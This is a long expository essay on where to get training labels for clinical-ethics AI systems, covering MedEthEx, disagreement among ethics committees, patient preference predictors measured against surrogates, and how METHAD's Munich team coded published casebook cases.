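A developer can avoid the wait by asking an ethicist to label cases written for the purpose. Anderson, Anderson and Armen did this in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) for MedEthEx, the earlier prototype that Meier and colleagues knew of when they built METHAD. MedEthEx handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

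The user scores both actions on the duties of non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for maximal satisfaction. If a patient will probably die without an antibiotic, trying again scores 2 for non-maleficence and accepting the refusal scores −2, so the difference (trying again minus accepting) is 4. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous, which makes the difference −3. If it isn't, for instance because the patient believes a false rumour, accepting scores 1 and the difference is −2.

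The training set had four cases, each with one required answer. The numbers show the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| The patient refuses | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours about its safety | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
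| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, probably because of depression | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

The answers came from the judgments of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote a book on deciding for others, and from the project's own ethicist. MedEthEx learned from these answers by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that are true of every positive example and false of every negative one. For the chemotherapy patient, "try again is better than accept" is a positive example and the reverse is a negative one.

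The rules it found amount to trying again if the autonomy difference is −2 and either the non-maleficence difference is at least 1 or the beneficence difference is at least 3. In other words, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule also gives an answer for the other 14 possible combinations of scores. Suppose a patient believes a rumour and refuses a drug that would prevent some harm without improving his quality of life. The difference is 2 for non-maleficence, 0 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, so the health worker should try again.

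Unlike a long list of weights, this rule is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute. But the person who scores the case makes much of the moral judgment. If that person thinks the man with the facial growth has accepted his appearance, his refusal counts as fully autonomous, the autonomy difference changes from −2 to −3, and the answer changes from "try again" to "accept". Clinicians often disagree about this kind of question, as the survey on refusals of life-sustaining treatment showed.

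MedEthEx also cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. Suppose a second ethicist gives the chemotherapy patient the same scores but answers "accept". No set of rules can make trying again both better and not better than accepting for the same three numbers. When MedEthEx fails, the developer can at least see the conflict. A model trained to minimise squared error would output 0.5, the average of the two answers, which can hide it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their system can learn only as far as ethical experts agree.

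Anderson and Anderson later extended the approach to other domains in *GenEth*, still relying on principles that a consensus of ethicists would support. Training only on cases where ethicists agree makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out many of the cases on which a hospital would want advice.

### Whether another committee would agree

A label for "what a committee would advise" is useful only if committees tend to give similar advice. In the pilot study *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, Pedersen, Akre and Førde (2009) observed nine Norwegian hospital committees discussing the same written case. Both the discussions and the conclusions varied, apparently because members interpreted the case differently and had different knowledge and experience. Some committees neglected important aspects of the case. All nine worked in one country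 with the same national support, so labels collected from several countries would probably vary more.

More quantitative data exist for research ethics committees, whose task is different because they can demand changes to a proposed study or refuse approval. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of three exercises in which several English committees received the same application.

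Two of the 15 committees picked at random would have agreed 49% of the time. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six gave an unfavourable one, which makes 105 possible pairs. Both committees gave a provisional opinion in 36 pairs and an unfavourable one in 15, so 51 pairs agreed.

| Proposed study | Committees | Opinions | Pairs that agreed | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
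| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 |
| A sleep box for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 |
| Withholding milk feeds around blood transfusions in premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 0.32 |

In the first two exercises, the committees knew they were taking part in a comparison and could not question the researchers, so some provisional opinions may only mean that they wanted more information. The third was closer to a real review because the committees did not know about the comparison and the researchers replied to their concerns. All three refusals in that exercise were over a plan to enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

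The consistency score is the share of a committee's concerns that more than half of the committees also raised. It overstates how much the committees disagreed. In the sleep-box exercise, one committee raised 13 of the 14 most common concerns but scored only 0.35 because it also raised 24 others. A low score may therefore come from thoroughness or fussiness about paperwork. More worryingly, Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason why discussions with similar minutes ended in different opinions. If the same is true of clinical committees, their minutes would not give a model enough information to predict their advice.

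A Japanese study shows how far ethicists' labels might differ from clinicians'. *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* (Nagao, Kadooka and Asai, 2014) examined all 60 requests that a free national consultation service handled between 2006 and 2011. Most came from health professionals. Teams of three to five volunteers discussed each request by email and sent back advice they had agreed on.

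| Client's opinion and team's advice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion for the same reasons | 10 |
| Same conclusion for different reasons | 16 |
| Different conclusions | 9 |
| Client's opinion unclear, or no decision from the team | 23 |
| Other | 2 |

Clients and teams agreed in 26 (74%) of the 35 cases where both reached a conclusion, but they gave the same reasons in only 10 of the 35. In a dataset that records only conclusions, the 26 agreements would look the same, although different reasons could lead to different answers for the next patient. Agreement was less common when the patient could not decide or might not be able to (14 of 37 cases) than when the patient could decide (12 of 17).

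The advice was also difficult to code. One patient in their 80s had lung disease and had already been on a ventilator twice. The client favoured a tracheostomy and renewed ventilation if the patient's breathing worsened. The team advised confirming the wishes of the patient and family, weighing the ventilator's benefits against its burdens, and giving sedation if the patient was not intubated. Nagao and colleagues present this as a disagreement in which the team favoured comfort care, but they also describe the team as withholding a decision. A developer could reasonably label the case "do not ventilate" or leave the label blank.

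Ethicists' advice can also diverge from the patient's own instructions. In *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (2007), Fox, Daskal and Stocking asked ethics consultants about hypothetical patients. Nagao and colleagues report that when a patient had no chance of regaining consciousness, the recommendations were unrelated to whether the patient had an advance directive asking for all life-prolonging treatment. Labels from these consultants would therefore be poor evidence of what the patients wanted, although many legal systems give the directive priority.

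### What the minutes leave out

If a committee of ten advises another week of ventilation, the minutes could read the same whether all ten favoured it from the start or four gave way after an hour. The six-step method aims at consensus, although the University of Oslo warns against false consensus and says a committee considering an open case need not be unanimous. The Japanese teams typically spent a week building consensus and sent the client only the final version. A developer who wants a soft label can't recover the original split from a document that records only the final advice. Asking each member to write down an answer before and after the discussion would preserve the split.

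Minutes can also repeat the referring clinician's account of the case. In the national study by Magelssen and colleagues, some clinicians complained that the presentation was incomplete or biased, or that a few people had dominated the meeting. Relatives attended 13 of 61 consultations and patients attended four. In six of the 16 cases where committees answered a question about the presence of patients or relatives, they said it had brought out new and important information. Similar information was probably missing from some meetings that no patient or relative attended, and a reader could not tell this from the minutes.

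To protect privacy, the University of Oslo recommends removing identifying details from minutes used for teaching or research, even if that means changing facts. Changing a patient's age from 82 to 70 might be harmless in a seminar, but in a training set it pairs the committee's advice with a patient the committee never discussed. Developers should work from the original facts where consent and secure storage allow it, or at least find out which fields were altered.

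Some records contain very little. The four municipal committees wrote a full report for 30 of their 54 cases and only keywords for 23. Magelssen and Karlsen (2021), in *Clinical ethics committees in nursing homes*, relied on two interviews as well as the written report to understand how a single consultation had helped.

The hospital's interests may also influence the advice, because the hospital appoints the committee members and employs most of them. Managers attended 25 of the 61 consultations in the national study. A manager's presence on the committee can ensure that the hospital acts on a problem, but the University of Oslo warns that it may mute criticism of the leadership and that management may use the committee as an alibi for difficult decisions. Some countries don't allow managers as members.

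The Japanese consultants worked outside the hospitals they advised. In one group of cases, patients with advanced illness wanted treatment that their clinicians thought harmful. The clinicians' reasons included the rules they worked under. The consultants also advised against the treatment, but added that a hospital's administrative system does not take precedence over the patient's best interests. A label that recorded only "do not treat" would omit this difference in reasoning.

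A dataset should also record who sat on each committee. Of the four municipal committees, only one had an academic ethicist, two had a lawyer, and three had clergy. If the committees with a lawyer advise against restraining confused patients more often than the others, a model trained without this information may attribute the difference to the patients. National traditions matter too. An earlier study by some of the same Japanese researchers suggested that, for end-of-life care in Alzheimer's disease, Japanese consultants tend to put the patient's best interests first, while American consultants tend to start from the patient's preferences.

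### Which cases committees see and publish

Clinicians settle most ethical problems on the ward, and Magelssen and colleagues think that only a small share reaches a hospital committee. Some clinicians have never heard of the committee. According to the University of Oslo, others see asking for help as a defeat, doubt that outsiders would have useful views, or feel that contacting the committee is like whistle-blowing.

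Courts mostly see disputes that nobody could settle, whereas committees also see clinicians who are unsure. Doctors who are confident but wrong have little reason to ask, so their cases are largely missing. Of the 40 municipal cases whose origin is known, none came from a physician outside the committee. A model trained on referrals would therefore learn from few cases in which a doctor was confident but wrong, although advice may do the most good in those cases.

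Many clinicians also come to the consultation with a plan. In the national study, 27 of 45 (60%) wanted support for their own decision, and these clinicians rated the consultation most useful on average. Only seven of about 50 agreed even somewhat that the meeting had changed their opinion. Perhaps most of the plans were sound, but committees may also hesitate to contradict a colleague who wants reassurance. In that case, the label is the doctor's opinion, attributed to the committee. A developer could check for this by comparing the committee's advice with the clinician's plan from before the meeting, if someone wrote it down.

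Authors and editors also select which cases to publish with readers in mind. The people involved in the nursing-home consultation that Magelssen and Karlsen describe considered it successful. That makes it a sensible example of how a committee can help, but a collection of such cases would exaggerate how often committees succeed. A casebook editor may also want a striking conflict, a clear lesson or an even balance between treating and stopping, so the share of cases in a book that end with "stop" may not match how often committees advise stopping.

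*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that METHAD learned from 69 committee cases published in the medical ethics literature. Published cases are much easier to obtain than confidential minutes, but editors often choose cases with enough detail to discuss. A developer who uses them should therefore test the system on consecutive cases from at least one committee, including routine ones.

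### Moral expertise or skill in process

Even with complete minutes from every case, we would not know whether an ethicist's advice deserves more weight than anyone else's. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues, 2017), a review of 54 articles, describes two opposed views. One is that moral problems in hospitals are too complex for the staff to handle alone, so they should consult an ethicist as a surgeon might consult a cardiologist. The other is that the ethicist should only help staff to think, because the staff bear the moral responsibility and the ethicist lacks the knowledge to recommend a course of action.

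Consultation services also vary in practice. In an American survey that the review summarises, 65% of services always made a recommendation and 6% never did. Only 41% of the people who gave consultations had formal, supervised training in ethics consultation.

The comparison with cardiologists is weak, because a cardiologist's patients get better or worse and an ethicist has no such record. A better argument for expertise is that someone who has spent years on ethical cases should make fewer of the mistakes in moral reasoning that others can recognise without knowing the right answer. Examples are overlooking an option, treating two similar patients differently for no reason, or saying "she can't recover" when you mean "she would recover with a disability". If fewer mistakes make a conclusion more likely to be right, an ethicist's advice is better evidence than a stranger's. It also helps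 that the people who ask for advice usually want to do the right thing. The philosopher Rasmussen, in work that Rasoal and colleagues review, points out that the situation is too complicated for them to see what the right thing is.

Suppose two careful ethicists have removed every such mistake, and one still advises continuing the ventilator while the other advises stopping. They give different weight to a small chance of a longer life and to the distress it would cost. Training has helped both explain the disagreement, but it has not shown whose weights are correct, and McGrath's independent check is missing here. The Views in Bioethics Survey found plenty of such disagreement among people who study these questions professionally. Rasmussen describes a further objection, that society values people's freedom to make their own moral decisions above getting those decisions right. On this view,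 even an ethicist who knew the right answer would have no authority to impose it. Rasmussen's own position is that ethics consultants have expertise, which takes training, but that their advice is not morally binding.

Both arguments seem sound within their limits. Together they suggest that a developer has reason to trust ethicists to find errors, but should not extend that trust to how they weigh values.

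If ethicists have moral expertise, their advice can serve as an imperfect label for the morally right answer. The developer should then prefer trained ethicists and have several of them label each case independently, though nobody could know how many labels were wrong.

If ethicists are skilled only in process, the recommendation is the least useful part of the record. Better labels would be the questions the committee asked, the facts it found missing, and the options it ruled out, with its reasons. A system trained on these could alert the woman's doctors that nobody had asked her family doctor about her values, without having to predict whether the ventilator should stay on.

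The process view also limits the authority of a predicted recommendation. If a committee's agreement about the woman carries authority, that is partly because her son and her doctors could speak and object before the committee reached it. A model's prediction of the same agreement for the next patient is made without that conversation. The prediction may still accurately forecast what a committee would say, and the doctors could use it to prepare for the meeting, but the next patient's family would have no reason to accept it as the result of a discussion they never had.

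## Patients' own choices as labels

A researcher can ask an adult who can still make decisions which treatments she would accept, and use her answers as labels. If a model predicted that she would refuse a ventilator and she says she would refuse it, the prediction was right, and nobody needs a theory of ethics to confirm it. However, hospitals would use the model for patients who can't answer, so developers can't check its predictions for those patients in this way.

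### Moving the ethics into a premise

Under the standard of substituted judgment, someone who decides for an incapacitated patient tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would decide now if she could, and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. For the woman on the ventilator, the reasoning might run:

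1. Doctors should follow the choice that the patient would have made.
2. She would have refused the ventilator.
3. So the doctors should stop it.

A preference model predicts only what a patient would choose. Its developer doesn't need labels for what is right because they have already assumed that the right treatment is the one the patient would choose. Accurate predictions don't support that assumption, and some people reject it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had experience as surrogates. Five would not use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests, as English judges also do.

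Line 2 is not purely factual. Suppose a man needs an intravenous drug but is so afraid of needles that he would refuse it, although he badly wants to live. The label would be "refuse" if it recorded his actual choice and "accept" if it recorded the choice that fits his values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, favour the label that fits his values. That seems humane, but this label is harder to check than a recorded refusal, because someone has to judge that the refusal came from fear and should not count.

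### Predictions from similar people and from personal records

The proposal for a patient preference predictor goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler worked it out in detail in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested large surveys asking people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

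*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A doctor enters these facts into a computer. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, the doctor has strong evidence that the patient would too.

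In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed using the patient's own texts and records instead. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it. The developer would fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on her material. The developer could train it on medically relevant documents more often than on, say, her shopping history, to give those documents more influence.

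| | Patient preference predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's background and medical situation | The medical situation, given to a model already fine-tuned on the patient's emails, posts, health records or questionnaire answers |
| Label | Survey respondents' choices in hypothetical situations | Mostly the next word of the patient's own texts; her stated treatment choices, if she recorded any |
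| Output | The probability that she would want a treatment | Her likely choice, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be |

Language models normally learn by predicting the next word, which explains the label in the last column. Fine-tuning on S's emails directly trains a model to write like her. Earp and colleagues cite models that imitated the published work of three members of their own team and of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but they admit that it is a big step from such tasks to life-and-death choices. The developer could find out whether a model that writes like S also chooses like her only by testing it on treatment questions that she had answered herself and that had been kept out of training.

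### How well surrogates predict

Either kind of model should be compared with surrogates, the people hospitals already ask. Researchers usually test surrogates by asking a patient about a hypothetical scenario, such as whether she would want to be revived if her heart stopped while she was in a coma after a stroke. The surrogate separately predicts her answer. Shalowitz and colleagues report that across 16 studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients chose did no better than those assigned by law. A review of dementia studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71%, but the results range from 33% to 100%.

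Evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. In the dementia review, one study of 50 pairs linked earlier discussions to a 29% increase in accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, which is about older couples, cites research in which such conversations only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. Some surrogates may also be reporting their own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values seemed to influence what they recommended for patients with dementia.

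*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin toss, that seems inconsistent with 68%. But a coin toss is too low a baseline, because a program that always gives the most common answer may be right much more than 50% of the time. The stroke study *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* provides enough data on 200 pairs to calculate how accurate such a program would have been.

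| Patient's choice | Surrogates correct | Always predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three scenarios, the surrogates did worse than a program that used no information about the individual patient. Only five patients refused the drug in the first scenario, and only one of their surrogates predicted it, so the kappa is 0.18 despite 96% agreement. A new model should therefore be more accurate than both the surrogates and always predicting the most common answer.

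### Tests of preference models

Shalowitz and colleagues tried a simple rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. If the woman on the ventilator has a 5% chance of such a recovery, the rule predicts that she would want to continue. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates scored above their usual 68%.

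For years there was little further testing. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 publications and found only one based on empirical research. The preference predictors it lists were all still hypothetical.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had doubted that language models could predict patients' preferences. They and their colleagues then used other machine-learning methods to build a predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and ageing, and the label was whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data that hospitals are likely to have, and a third used richer personal information.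 In fivefold cross-validation, which tests a model on each fifth of the participants in turn after training it on the rest, accuracy reached 70.6%.

All three models did better than the participants' partners. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast about the study, puts the partners' accuracy at around 58%. About 800 participants had a partner who answered, and many partners said they didn't know. If each "don't know" counts as a mistake, a model that has to choose yes or no has an advantage, although a doctor might prefer a "don't know" to a confident wrong guess. How good an accuracy of 70.6% is also depends on how many participants wanted CPR. If 65% did, a program that always answered "yes" would score about six points lower.

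The podcast's hosts were surprised that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted the answers better than personal values did. This is some evidence against the personalised approach, although the survey used standard questions and did not include anyone's letters or emails.

Earp and colleagues see more promise in a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used language models to simulate them. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues remark that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates, but the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their answers, while the 68% accuracy rate for surrogates is not. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match 0.85 × 0.80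 = 68% of them, the same rate as surrogates. Most of the questions were also not about medical treatment.

Language models have done less well with only a few examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether they could predict a person's choices between kidney patients after seeing 20 of that person's earlier choices. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached about 82% accuracy. The examples therefore contained information that the language models did not use. A personalised predictor would rely on fine-tuning and might do better.

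*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* also tested GPT-4, which predicted the answers of 50 synthetic cancer patients, each with 48 choices between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which uses synthetic data on accepting a kidney transplant, reports that earlier work reached about 70% accuracy for average choices, and treats individual differences as an open question. Synthetic patients' answers come from a statistical model of real patients' choices, so they are probably more regular than the answers of someone who is frightened or has misunderstood the question.

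### Resuscitation orders in the medical record

Resuscitation is an obvious use for these models because doctors have to decide within seconds. Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022), in *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, interviewed staff at a university hospital. The staff said they acted under time pressure, knew too little about what patients wanted, and let their own biases affect decisions. Many were open to AI support.

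Hospital records contain many do-not-resuscitate orders that could serve as labels, but these orders may not reflect patients' own choices. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. A model could therefore predict such orders perfectly and still often be wrong about what patients want.

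The errors may also differ between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. If a patient declines an order because she fears staff will neglect her, the missing order reflects her view of the hospital more than her view of CPR. A model trained on these records would predict that similar patients want CPR, even in a hospital they trust.

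Asking patients directly avoids this problem, but their answers depend on what they have heard. Fewer than 20% of patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive to go home, and many people expect CPR to work far more often. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with advanced cancer patients in an emergency department. Advice written by a language model was no less effective than clinicians' advice at influencing the patients' preferences. A developer should therefore store each patient's answer with the information they received.

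### Choices made while well

A healthy person who says she would refuse a ventilator may choose differently when she can't breathe. She may also give the answer she thinks will impress the interviewer. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that advance directives and surrogates' predictions have the same weakness. That is a fair defence of using a model alongside them, but it doesn't show that any of the three is accurate. A model and a surrogate can both predict the hypothetical answer correctly and still be wrong about the real choice.

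Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Suppose, pessimistically, that 30% of yes-or-no answers reverse before the patient falls ill, and that nobody can tell which. A model that matches 70% of the earlier answers would then match only 58% of the current ones (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A surrogate who matches 68% of the earlier answers would drop to about 57%. However, unlike a model trained on a survey from five years ago, a surrogate who visits every week might notice that the patient has changed her mind.

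Once a patient has lost capacity, nobody can confirm the prediction with her. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, they will never be able to. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she values, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could make predictions from older data and compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards.

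Such studies would be closer to real use but would still leave out some patients. Earp and colleagues point out that predictors offer the most to people who have no surrogate. The Swiss comparison with partners could include only people who had a partner, so it provides little evidence about someone who lives alone and whom nobody at the hospital knows.

### The patient who differs from her group

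Suppose that 90 of 100 similar patients would refuse antibiotics. A model given only their group predicts refusal for everyone and makes ten mistakes. Surrogates who are right 68% of the time make 32. The model is much more accurate overall, but it is wrong about all ten patients who want treatment. If the surrogates' mistakes were spread evenly across the patients, the surrogates would be right about roughly seven of those ten.

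The five patients who refused the stroke drug suggest that surrogates may be no better in practice at spotting the exceptions. Shalowitz and colleagues also did not assume that everyone in a group wants the same thing. They expected a predictor to make mistakes and asked whether it would make fewer than surrogates do. Still, a developer should report accuracy separately for patients who hold the minority view, because a model can have high overall accuracy and always be wrong about them.

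Some critics object to predictions from group data even when they are correct. They argue that respecting the woman on the ventilator means acting on her own reasons, and being 82 is not one of them. A personalised predictor answers part of this objection because it might draw on, for example, an old email in which she described a relative's stroke and said she would never want to live like that. Her son and her doctors could read the email and judge how much it proves.

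But if they can read the email, they may not need the model. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises this dilemma for personalised predictors. The model seems to add little when a patient has written clearly about life support, and it has little evidence to use when she has written only about gardening. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* notes that some patients, such as young people injured in accidents, may never have expressed any preference. The case for a personalised predictor is strongest between these extremes, when a patient has left thousands of indirect clues that no relative could read in time. No test has yet shown that a model can accurately predict treatment choices from such clues.

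Starke and Jox warned that a fine-tuned language model could also fill the gaps with the opinions most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can reduce by changing how they fine-tune the model. Until someone tests this, a supposedly personal prediction may instead reflect the views of an unidentified group.

### A prediction is not consent

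If a shop correctly guesses which coat you would buy and charges your card, you haven't agreed to buy it. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) argues similarly that giving a patient the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting her autonomy. But it also argues that predictors have value, because they could honour a patient's individuality and relieve her relatives of some of the burden.

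People could authorise a predictor while they are well and choose which data it may use. Earp and colleagues also describe a proposal that goes further, in which the model drafts an advance directive and the person corrects and approves it. The final document records the person's own decision and gives the developer a better label, since each correction shows where the prediction was wrong.

Many people may prefer to leave the decision to someone they trust. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients wanted their surrogates to decide. The confidence interval is wide (17% to 90%), mainly because one study found only 2%. The wording of the question affects these answers too. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after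 learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants.

The surrogates supported substituted judgment less than their support for predictors suggests. Of the 26 interviewed, 21 liked the idea of predictors, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. A hospital that follows line 1 of the argument would have to tell some families that the patient's predicted wishes count for more than their own.

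### Questions that a patient's choice cannot settle

If two patients need the last intensive-care bed and both would choose to have it, the correct label is "yes" for both patients. Even perfect predictions of patients' choices would therefore leave the hospital without a rule for allocating beds.

For a newborn, the question of what the patient would have chosen has no clear answer. RN, the boy in Manchester, never had the capacity to form a view about ventilation, so he had no preference that a prediction could match. A developer could use what his parents wanted, or what other people say they would want in his place, but those labels would record other people's values. The same problem arises with adults who have never been able to make such decisions.

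The woman on the ventilator did once have views, and a predictor might estimate a 95% chance that she would want to continue. That would support her son's account of her wishes, but it would not end the dispute, because her doctors think the treatment is futile. Patients have a right to refuse treatment but generally not to demand it, so a well-supported prediction that she would refuse could be enough to stop the ventilator. If the prediction is that she would accept, the doctors still have to decide whether to keep offering the treatment. To help with that decision, a system needs more than her wishes, which are only one of the inputs METHAD uses.

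## From case report to training data: the METHAD system

METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) takes in a patient's wishes and the expected benefits and harms of a treatment, and outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). A team of ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich published it in 2022 as a proof of concept. Of the five AI tools for clinical ethics that Benzinger and colleagues listed a year later, only METHAD had been built. It is still a pilot, but its builders described how they turned printed cases into training data, including a mistake they had to repair.

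### Labels from seven casebooks

Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings because of their legal factors, and public surveys because a real case has too much detail for a large number of respondents to work through. They chose the kind of case that comes before clinical ethics committees, which fit their goal of reproducing the advice such committees usually give.

The team took cases from seven published collections, including two textbooks for medical students, because the records of its own hospital's committee might have reflected regional or national habits. If a book suggested a preferred solution, the team used that as the label. Otherwise, the institute's ethicists entered the decision they thought committees would most likely reach. The article doesn't report how many labels came from the books and how many from the ethicists.

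The first kind of label may be a textbook author's opinion rather than a committee's decision, and the second is a forecast, by the people building the system, of what a committee would decide. If the Munich ethicists thought committees were more willing to stop treatment than they are, METHAD would learn the same tendency, and a test against the ethicists' labels wouldn't reveal it. Sending a sample of the cases to real committees would have been a useful check, ideally with several committees per case because committees often disagree.

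A label could apparently be a fraction, since Meier and colleagues give an ethicists' judgment of 0.6 as an example when explaining how they scored METHAD. Like the 0.5 label for the woman on the ventilator, this number could mean several things, so a dataset that allows fractions should include an explanation of what they mean.

### Twenty inputs for one patient

For inputs, the team looked for variables that usually matter in committee discussions. Too many would overburden the form's users and too few would make the advice too general to help, so the team settled on 20, in four groups.

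| Group | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Background | Current health; the likely course without the treatment |
| Beneficence | Possible gains in life expectancy and quality of life; how likely they are; which of the two the patient puts first |
| Non-maleficence | Possible losses in life expectancy and quality of life; how likely they are; the patient's willingness to take the risk |
| Autonomy | Capacity to decide; whether the patient is of age; any advance directive and how well it applies; the surrogate's recommendation and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes |

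The likely course without treatment matters because an extra month of life may be a small gain for one patient and a very large one for another. For quality of life, users can pick a questionnaire that suits the illness and enter the score. The score can depend on who answers, because outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities.

Clinicians usually declare a patient either capable or incapable of deciding. The form adds "marginally capable" and "moderately capable" as an experiment, so that a patient's preferences can count for more as capacity increases.

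Justice is missing from the table because the principle requires fair distribution without defining fairness. Libertarians, communitarians, egalitarians and utilitarians define it differently, and countries do too, as their rules for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Meier and colleagues didn't want to build one of these positions into a pilot study. METHAD therefore considers a single patient, and its users have to deal with cost and scarcity themselves.

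However, leaving out an input doesn't remove its influence on the labels. Suppose a committee advised stopping the ventilator partly because another patient needed the bed. The label would be 0, but the form has no field for the bed, so training would link the label to something the form does record, such as the poor prognosis. METHAD would then give lower outputs for patients with a poor prognosis even in a hospital with empty beds.

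This is omitted-variable bias, which Meier and colleagues also discuss. In their example, the form has no field for a loss in quality of life, so METHAD would learn to favour any treatment that the patient accepts and that extends life enough, even if it caused excruciating pain.

### Coding one case by hand

One of the article's example cases concerns a 10-year-old with leukaemia whose parents have seen the strong side effects of chemotherapy and want all treatment stopped. The chemotherapy is highly effective, however, and the prognosis is very promising. The ethicists labelled the case in favour of continuing treatment. The article gives only this summary, so the entries below are one possible coding of the main inputs.

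| Input | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Likely course without chemotherapy | Early death | The coder's medical knowledge |
| Gain in life expectancy | Very large | The promising prognosis |
| Likelihood of the gain | High | The treatment's effectiveness |
| Loss in quality of life | Large but temporary | Strong side effects; "temporary" is an assumption |
| Likelihood of the loss | Certain | It is already happening |
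| Length or quality of life first? | Unknown | The summary omits the child's view |
| Willingness to take risks | Unknown | The summary omits the child's view |
| Capacity to decide | Marginal | A guess from the child's age |
| Of age? | No | The child is 10 |
| Surrogates' recommendation | Stop | The parents' request |
| Surrogates' knowledge of the patient's wishes | High or low | Depends on the coder |
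| Label | 1 (continue) | The ethicists' judgment |

Only about half of these entries come directly from the case. "Unknown" also needs its own code. If a coder enters 0.5 when a patient's willingness to take risks is unknown, the row looks the same as one for a patient who said she was moderately willing.

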